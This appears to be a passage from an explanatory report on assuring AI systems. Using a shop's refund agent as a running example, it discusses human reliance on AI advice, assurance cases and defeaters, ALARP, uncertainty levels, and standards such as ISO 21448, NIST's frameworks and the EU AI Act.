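Both changes improve accuracy equally. But a clerk who trusts all advice more catches only five of the agent's mistakes, down from 20, while one who gets better at spotting mistakes catches 50. A clerk who accepted everything would make 900 correct decisions and catch no mistakes, which would defeat the purpose of the review if the mistakes were serious. An experiment therefore has to report results for right and wrong advice separately to show whether reliance has become better matched to performance.

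### Accuracy figures and confidence scores

*First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. Both the accuracy that the researchers stated and the accuracy that participants observed affected their trust in the model.

People also weigh advice against their confidence in their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examines 206 cases in which 27 people first gave a different answer from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer in 82% of cases when they were least sure of their own, but in 36% when they were most sure. Relying on their own confidence in this way helps only if people know when they are right. The researchers chose this analysis after the experiment, so it is exploratory.

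A clerk can't use an overall accuracy figure to decide which recommendations to doubt, but a confidence score for each one might help. *First Impressions* also cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that showing a model's confidence can bring people's trust closer to what the model deserves. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), by contrast, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers in a question-answering task. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question did more, increasing appropriate switching by 12%. Rabanser and colleagues found that confidence didn't track success for most of the agents they tested on tau-bench, and even an attentive clerk would gain little from those agents' scores.

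### Explanations

Adding an explanation to an AI's advice improves people's performance only slightly on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between options. People who received an AI's advice with an explanation did better than people who worked alone, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of this benefit seems to come from the advice itself, because people who received an explanation did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received advice alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation would outperform about 54% of people who received only the advice.

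Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. In the comparison with advice alone, which covered 7,706 people, the effect was largest in the least reliable studies:

| Risk of bias in the study | Effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The analysis measures accuracy, not reliance, so it can't show whether people became better at spotting mistakes or just accepted more advice.

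Other experiments measured reliance directly. In *From Text to Trust*, people used a model's help to predict others' incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance on either task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation among 208 people. All three groups reported similar confidence and reliance. They were slightly more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong, but the largest gap in any group was about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

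Explanations can also raise trust without improving judgement. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling which were right. If the refund agent wrote a longer justification for each decision, the clerk might approve more of its mistakes.

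Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain these mixed results by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. In five studies, 731 people tried to find the way out of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Overreliance depended on how hard the task and the explanation were and on how much money was at stake, and explanations reduced it in some conditions. For the shop, this suggests showing the clerk the delivery date beside the relevant line of the policy, which takes seconds to check, instead of a paragraph of reasoning.

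None of these experiments showed people a certificate or an assurance report. A buyer who sees a certificate also has to judge whoever issued it. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends professional standards, public registers and disciplinary procedures for the experts who assess AI systems. These measures would give buyers better grounds for trust, but researchers would still have to test whether buyers consider them.

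### Trying out an assurance framework

Organisations can choose from many frameworks for assessing AI systems, but few are backed by good evidence that they help. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, cite a review which found that about two thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. They designed a framework for outside assessors, built around interviews and a grading scheme. They tried it on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing, and a private company's document-tagging tool, which the company had already abandoned.

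Two of the researchers carried out the assessments themselves, interviewing seven people about the housing tool and four about the document tool. They learned that the company had built its tool under pressure from leaders who wanted to show they were active in AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. One interviewee described it as "building something that no one was asking for". A staff member who used the housing tool wanted concrete information about its effects on people but had no way to get it.

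These findings are useful, but they concern validation more than verification, since a tool can work as specified and still be one that nobody needs. Assessors could also be expected to find serious problems in a project that had already failed. The researchers had no comparison group, so they can't show that the framework revealed more than ordinary interviews would have. They didn't interview anyone who needed housing. They also didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, which left the part of the framework that grades outcomes largely untested.

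The researchers also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked for their opinions. Most found it comprehensive and expected it to be usable, but none had applied it. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment. Three thought errors could arise, for example because assessors might judge the same system differently.

Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They suggest following teams for years, comparing those that use the framework with those that keep their existing practices, and tracking whether their systems improve. It would be much quicker to test the experts' worry about inconsistent judgements by having two assessors grade the same systems separately. If they often disagreed, buyers would know that the grades depend as much on the assessor as on the system.

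## Assurance cases and frameworks: removing uncertainty or managing it

The shop has a proof about its payment program, a count of clean tests and a clerk's weekly sample of live cases. These differ too much to average into one score, but an *assurance case* can combine them in an argument. Its author states a *top claim* that people want to rely on and divides it into narrower *subclaims* until evidence directly supports each one. At every step, the author must also explain why the lower claims, if true, establish the one above.

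### A small case for the refund agent

The shop's top claim is that no more than one request in 1,000 ends in a forbidden refund. Such a refund could reach a customer in two ways. The payment program might release a late refund because the recorded delivery date is wrong, or the agent might break some other rule, for example by refunding clearance goods that the policy excludes. The shop divides its limit between them and adds a subclaim about the future:

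- *Late refunds*: at most 0.2 per 1,000 requests. The proof rules out late refunds whenever the recorded date is correct. To check the dates, the shop compares last year's 520,000 requests with the carrier's own records. In 52 cases, or 0.1 per 1,000, a wrong date would have let a late refund through.
- *Other forbidden refunds*: at most 0.8 per 1,000 requests. The evidence is a run of tests without a failure.
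- *Lasting validity*: the shop will notice if either rate rises. The evidence is the clerk's weekly sample and a monitor that the shop has tried out on known forbidden refunds.

The first two subclaims support the top claim because every forbidden refund is either late or breaks another rule, and the two limits add up to one per 1,000.

Writing this down shows that the shop has run too few tests. The 2,995 clean tests support a limit of one per 1,000, but the shop has already given part of that limit to wrong delivery dates. The remaining limit of 0.8 per 1,000 needs 3,744 clean tests, so the shop has to run 749 more.

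Confidence also shrinks as subclaims accumulate. The check of delivery dates covers so many requests that it leaves little doubt, so the shop can be about 95% confident in the two rates together. If it were only 95% confident in each, its confidence in both could be as low as 90%, because the chances of error can add up. With ten such subclaims, it could be as low as 50%. Some methods calculate an overall confidence figure for a whole case, but *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) points out that the figures they start from are partly a matter of judgement. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate such figures to make a case look more rigorous than it is.

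### The doubt that survives

A *defeater* is a doubt that would break a link in the case if it proved correct. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, and an *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An *undercutting* defeater is a flaw in the reasoning, so that the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound. The shop might consider these:

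| Doubt | Kind | What the shop does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer boasts online of a refund for clearance goods | Rebutting | Reads the trace and finds that a clerk paid it, not the agent | Refuted |
| The clerk who graded the tests may have overlooked forbidden refunds | Undermining | Mixes in 100 known forbidden refunds, all of which the clerk catches | Refuted, after about 120 extra tests in case the clerk misses up to 3% |
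| The tests include too few foreign orders | Undercutting | Draws a new sample from this month's orders and repeats the tests | Refuted |
| Customers may discover a trick that no test contained | Undercutting | Finds no past data that could rule this out | Survives |

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares defeaters to hazards because engineers have to search for both. The search matters because people writing a case tend to look for evidence in its favour. To counter this, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend considering how well the same evidence would fit the opposite claim. For the refund agent, 100 clean tests are almost as likely at a failure rate of one per 1,000 as at a tenth of that rate, so they are only weak evidence for the lower rate. A run of 2,995 clean tests is much stronger evidence, because it is about 15 times as likely at the lower rate.

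*Defeater Cards* recommends recording why each doubt was included, how serious it is and, if someone dismisses it, why. A reviewer at the shop could then check whether the clerk caught all 100 planted refunds.

The doubt about new tricks is harder to handle. Under the rules in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), if an investigation can neither confirm nor refute a defeater, the claim it concerns remains unsupported, and so does every claim above it in the argument. The shop's top claim would then remain unsupported however many tests the agent passed.

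The shop could narrow the claim to customers who behave as they did when it collected the tests, but its manager also needs to know what happens if they don't. Capping daily refunds would limit the loss. If genuine refunds come to about $40,000 a day, the payment program could stop at $50,000 until a manager has looked into the reason. A new trick would then cost at most about $10,000 a day on top of the usual refunds. The manager still couldn't rule out a new trick, but could decide whether that loss is acceptable.

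### Trusting the architecture

Engineers disagree about whether such a remaining doubt is a defect in the assurance case or a normal part of it. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that assurance requires a justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound. They welcome the large amount of research that makes AI systems more reliable, but they don't count it as assurance unless someone can justify such a bound.

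Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways to keep a system dependable. *Fault avoidance* means building it so carefully that few or no faults remain, *fault tolerance* means catching errors before they cause a failure, and *resilience* means recovering afterwards. Aircraft engineers rely mainly on fault avoidance. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for machine learning at present, so they rely on guards and other protection around the model, an approach they call the *dependability* view.

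In its pure form, the dependability view gives the model no "credit", so the argument must hold however badly the model behaves. The shop's subclaim about late refunds meets this standard because the payment program blocks them whatever the agent does. The subclaim about other forbidden refunds doesn't, because it relies on the agent's test results. Engineers took a similar approach in the past when they had to use commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems and built protection around it.

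British nuclear operators justify computer systems in two ways. They show that the developers followed excellent practices throughout, and they have independent assessors examine the finished system. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, the consultancy Adelard expects AI to make both harder. Good practice for developing AI is still changing, and assessors can often do little more than test a trained model from the outside.

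Errors in an AI model are also difficult to repair. A developer can correct a conventional program by changing one line, but retraining a model to fix one error can alter its behaviour on every input and introduce new errors. Adelard concludes that eliminating all errors in an AI component is "effectively impossible", and recommends assuring the wider system, including the people who operate it.

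### Assuring the model itself

Under what Bloomfield and Rushby call the *trustworthiness* view, careful training, testing and analysis can justify trust in the model itself. Dong and colleagues estimated failure rates from small regions around many inputs and designed templates for turning such estimates into a safety argument about the model. AMLAS, a British guide, shows developers how to add to the safety case at each stage of building a model. Its designers stress that the result means little without an account of the system and environment in which the model will work.

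This approach has succeeded on a small scale. Burton and Herd describe a 2021 assurance case for a simple function that used an unusually transparent kind of machine learning. The developers could establish the relevant properties of both the model and its environment with high certainty, so they could build a comprehensive argument. Their success is good evidence that model-level assurance is possible for some systems, but little evidence about whether it is possible for a language model with billions of parameters.

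Bloomfield and Rushby object that supporters of the trustworthiness view often fail to assess realistically what harm a system could do and how much confidence its use would require. Supporters reply that a guard for a car on a public road usually depends on neural networks itself, so nobody can assure the guard without assuring those networks. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and conclude that both views are necessary and that most real systems fall somewhere between the two.

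Customers also can't base their trust in a model on evidence they never see. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies building on the most advanced models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers don't currently provide one. Until they do, the shop has to rely on its own tests and on the software around the agent.

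### Governing what nobody can predict

A third position assumes that some unpredictability will remain whatever engineers do. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* that nobody can account for every source of error in an AI system. Even a system with no detectable errors could produce formally correct but unwanted results that nobody could have foreseen when it went into use. The refund agent would do this if it followed the policy perfectly and refused a refund for a vase that arrived broken.

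Taddeo and colleagues therefore want governance to focus on teams of people and machines instead of AI systems alone. They recommend shared standards for composing these teams, certification of how predictable the AI systems are, and procedures for auditing the teams. They would also adapt the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

Under ALARP, some risks are too high to accept at all. A lower risk is tolerable only if its owner keeps reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it would gain. Suppose the agent pays five forbidden refunds a week, half the number the shop tolerates, at an average of $40 each, or $10,400 a year. A new check that prevents half of them would save $5,200 a year. If the shop treats a cost of more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, it must add the check unless the check costs more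 than $15,600 a year, even though the shop is already within its limit.

Taddeo and colleagues acknowledge that an ALARP scheme would not be enough alone, and call for additional policy, guidance and training. The emphasis on teams also needs care, because Adelard warns that organisations often add a person to take the blame when something goes wrong, even though that person may have no way to recognise the AI system's mistakes. Supervision works only if the supervisor can tell when to step in and still has time to reach a safe outcome. A clerk who approves hundreds of refunds a day would make the shop's team appear safer than it is.

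### Sorting the uncertainty that remains

Governing uncertainty requires some idea of how much there is. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, defines an acceptably safe system with a formula much like the one for an overall failure rate:

Σ P(i) over inputs where A and G both hold / Σ P(i) over inputs where A holds ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in use. A stands for the assumptions about the operating envelope, and G for what the system guarantees within it. AC, the *acceptance criterion*, is the lowest acceptable probability that the system meets its guarantees. AC is 0.999 for the shop's limit of one failure per 1,000.

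Nobody can know P(i) exactly for a place as complicated as a city street, so developers measure a failure rate on a sample and infer the real one. Burton and Herd call the difference between the two the *assurance gap*. They sort the uncertainty about it into four levels, which they adapt from work by Dow:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Which customers will write next week |
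| 2 | How precisely the evidence supports an estimate | How far 3,744 clean tests can bound the failure rate |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the tests resemble real requests |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands how the system and its surroundings work | Whether there are kinds of trick that nobody has imagined |

More tests of the same kind reduce only the uncertainty at level 2. A developer who reports a narrow statistical interval may therefore not have reduced the larger uncertainties. At level 4, uncertainty can't be reliably quantified, so an assessor has to rely mostly on judgement.

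Burton and Herd apply this to software that recognises pedestrians. Nobody can completely define what a pedestrian looks like, which leaves severe (level 4) uncertainty. They suggest making the task easier instead of trying to perfect the definition. The developer could require the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, or restrict where it drives. Evidence from the road can later justify relaxing a restriction. If that evidence contradicts an assumption in the safety argument, the operator may have to tighten the restrictions or withdraw the car.

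Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, suggest a counterpart to ALARP that requires developers to be as certain as is reasonably possible. They describe their outline as partly speculative, and the principle does not establish how much certainty is enough. It is useful because it directs effort at what people don't know, whereas ALARP starts from a risk that someone has already estimated.

### Where standards and laws stand

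Commercial aviation has the clearest numerical bound. American rules describe catastrophic failures as ones that nobody expects to occur during the working life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to one billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes, which leads to the familiar target of one failure in a billion hours.

Although aviation is the strictest industry, it also manages the remaining uncertainty in case the bound it demands is wrong. Aircraft must be built so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, airlines must report incidents promptly, and the American regulator orders repairs or, in extreme cases, grounds a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are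 imperfect.

For cars, the international standard ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for example because a camera system fails to recognise an unusual vehicle. It defines safety as the absence of *unreasonable* risk, so some risk may remain. Burton explains that developers must set a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal, along with *validation targets*, which are measurable results that would support the claim that the system meets the criterion. The standard thus requires a bound on risk but not proof that the bound holds for every input, since no one can provide that. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) similarly argues that developers of automated driving in general can reduce the risk from an open world but never eliminate it, and must show that the remaining risk is acceptable by society's standards.

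The American standard UL 4600 requires an assurance case that covers an autonomous product's whole life, according to *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025). The paper also describes a proposal by Koopman and Widen to define safety as meeting a set of constraints, which would include reducing risk sufficiently and fulfilling legal and ethical duties. Under that definition, the low crash rate of Waymo's cars would not make up for their illegally passing school buses.

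The American standards agency NIST leans furthest towards managing uncertainty. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, sets no level of acceptable risk and cautions that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. Under Measure 2.6, organisations have to show that a system's remaining risk is within their own tolerance and that it can fail safely. The framework also calls for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

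In August 2026, NIST published a draft evaluation method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments until 6 October. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists its four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation starts with what it needs to know, chooses measurements that could provide the answer, carries them out, and works out which conclusions the results justify. The draft contains no list of tests that every system must pass.

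The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, expects providers of high-risk systems to remove the risks they can and manage the rest. Article 9 requires them to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set beforehand. Article 72 requires them to keep collecting and analysing performance data after sale.

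The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The duties in Articles 9 and 72 were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider therefore has to check the current date for its type of system. An agent that only handles shop refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

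### When nobody can estimate the worst outcome

ALARP works well for ordinary forbidden refunds because the shop can count them. It works badly for disasters that have never happened. Suppose the payment program had no daily cap, and the shop feared that the agent might one day empty its bank account, at a cost of $2 million. A guard against this would cost $20,000 a year. The decision depends on a probability that nobody knows:

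| Chance of the disaster per request | Expected loss per year | Does ALARP require the guard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $104,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 10 billion | $104 | No |

Experience can't show which rate is right in any reasonable time, because even at the higher rate the shop has a 95% chance of getting through a year of 520,000 requests without the disaster. A manager who wanted to avoid paying for the guard could choose the lower rate, call the remaining risk acceptable and point to a clean record, using the idea of managing uncertainty as an excuse to ignore it.

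People who favour managing uncertainty can reply that this misuses their approach. Taddeo and colleagues hold that the greater the impact of the decisions a system supports, the lower the acceptable risk must be. Burton and Herd use the economist Frank Knight's distinction between decisions in which people know the probabilities and decisions in which they don't. In their view, the purpose of safety assurance is to make the first kind possible wherever certainty is out of reach, and to avoid the second. On that principle, the shop shouldn't let the agent control the account until it has restricted what the agent can do.

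The reply succeeds only if someone can tell whether a system meets Taddeo and colleagues' lower threshold and can enforce it. An organisation that wants to release a product has a reason to classify severe uncertainty as mild, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims that the probability is low, and an outsider should be able to inspect their reasons.

Managing uncertainty is harder to justify when the harm is irreversible. Much of the appeal of this approach is that operators can learn from failures, correct the cause and widen the operating envelope as evidence accumulates. The shop can recover from a week of forbidden refunds. But no one can learn from a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it, and even a smaller harm, such as a single death, is permanent for the victim.

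Bloomfield and Rushby accept resilience as a strategy when some failures are tolerable, but not directly for systems that are "too important to fail". For those, they would use resilience techniques to detect near misses early enough for people to act. They tentatively suggest that a risk to humanity's existence might call for a failure rate of about one in a trillion. No feasible test could support that figure, so the justification would have to come from understanding the system or from limits on what it can do. Where neither is available, their position implies that the system should not be deployed.

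### When the demand for a bound does harm

Refusing to deploy a system can also cause harm. Germany had about 3,200 traffic deaths a year when Herbert Diess, who has headed Volkswagen, remarked that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the remark to suggest that the public may demand cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. But rejecting cars that were ten times safer would leave Germany with about 2,900 preventable deaths a year.

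Waymo's record raises the same problem with real data. A regulator who insisted on a proven bound on deaths before allowing any driverless trips would still not have allowed them. If people had driven Waymo's miles instead, there might have been about 840 more injury crashes.

Supporters of the dependability view reply that the bound they demand depends on the harm, so the refund agent needs only weak assurance. They also apply the bound to the whole system, so a model that nobody can assure may still be useful inside an architecture that limits what it can do. They add that assurance should support innovation by anticipating hazards. These replies work well for the refund agent but less well for a car in traffic, which no simple guard can fully protect.

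If a regulator accepts only cases in which no doubt remains, developers also have a reason to leave doubts out. Barrett and colleagues warn that a well-written safety case no longer shows that anybody understands the system, because companies work under time pressure and AI can now generate coherent documents. They propose that the person who decides on a release should have to explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it and revise it. That person should also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, including a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tested whether it reveals how well a real decision-maker understands a case.

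Looser frameworks have this problem too. Marks, a risk consultant, expects companies to turn the TEVV-Athlon into a checklist despite its flexible design, and reports that NIST warns against making a measure into a target. *AssuranceOps*, from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, describes how people write a case late, update it by hand and eventually stop updating it, so it describes a system that no longer exists. DNV proposes reviewing the case automatically whenever the model, its data or its surroundings change. DNV sells assurance services and offers no measurements of whether this works, but cases clearly do need review after such changes. If the shop replaced its model and kept the old case, the subclaim about other forbidden refunds would rest on tests of an agent it no longer uses.

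### What the positions have in common

Engineers who hold these views would give the shop much the same advice. They would keep the payment program, because a simple guard removes the doubt about late refunds with less effort than testing would. They would start the agent on domestic orders and add foreign ones once there was enough evidence to support it. They would also approve of the daily cap, which takes very little effort and spares the shop from estimating the chance that the agent will empty its account.

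Their disagreement matters most when a serious harm is possible and no simple guard can prevent it. Suppose the shop wanted the agent to tell customers whether a product could trigger a severe allergy. A conventional program could check the listed ingredients, but couldn't judge every answer the agent might write. Someone who takes the dependability view would restrict the agent to quoting the label or keep it away from such questions, while someone who takes the trustworthiness view might let it answer in its own words, given strong enough evidence about the model. Under Taddeo and colleagues' approach, the shop would set a very low threshold for risk and examine the agent together with the staff who supervise it. With present evidence about language models, quoting the label is the easiest of these choices to justify.
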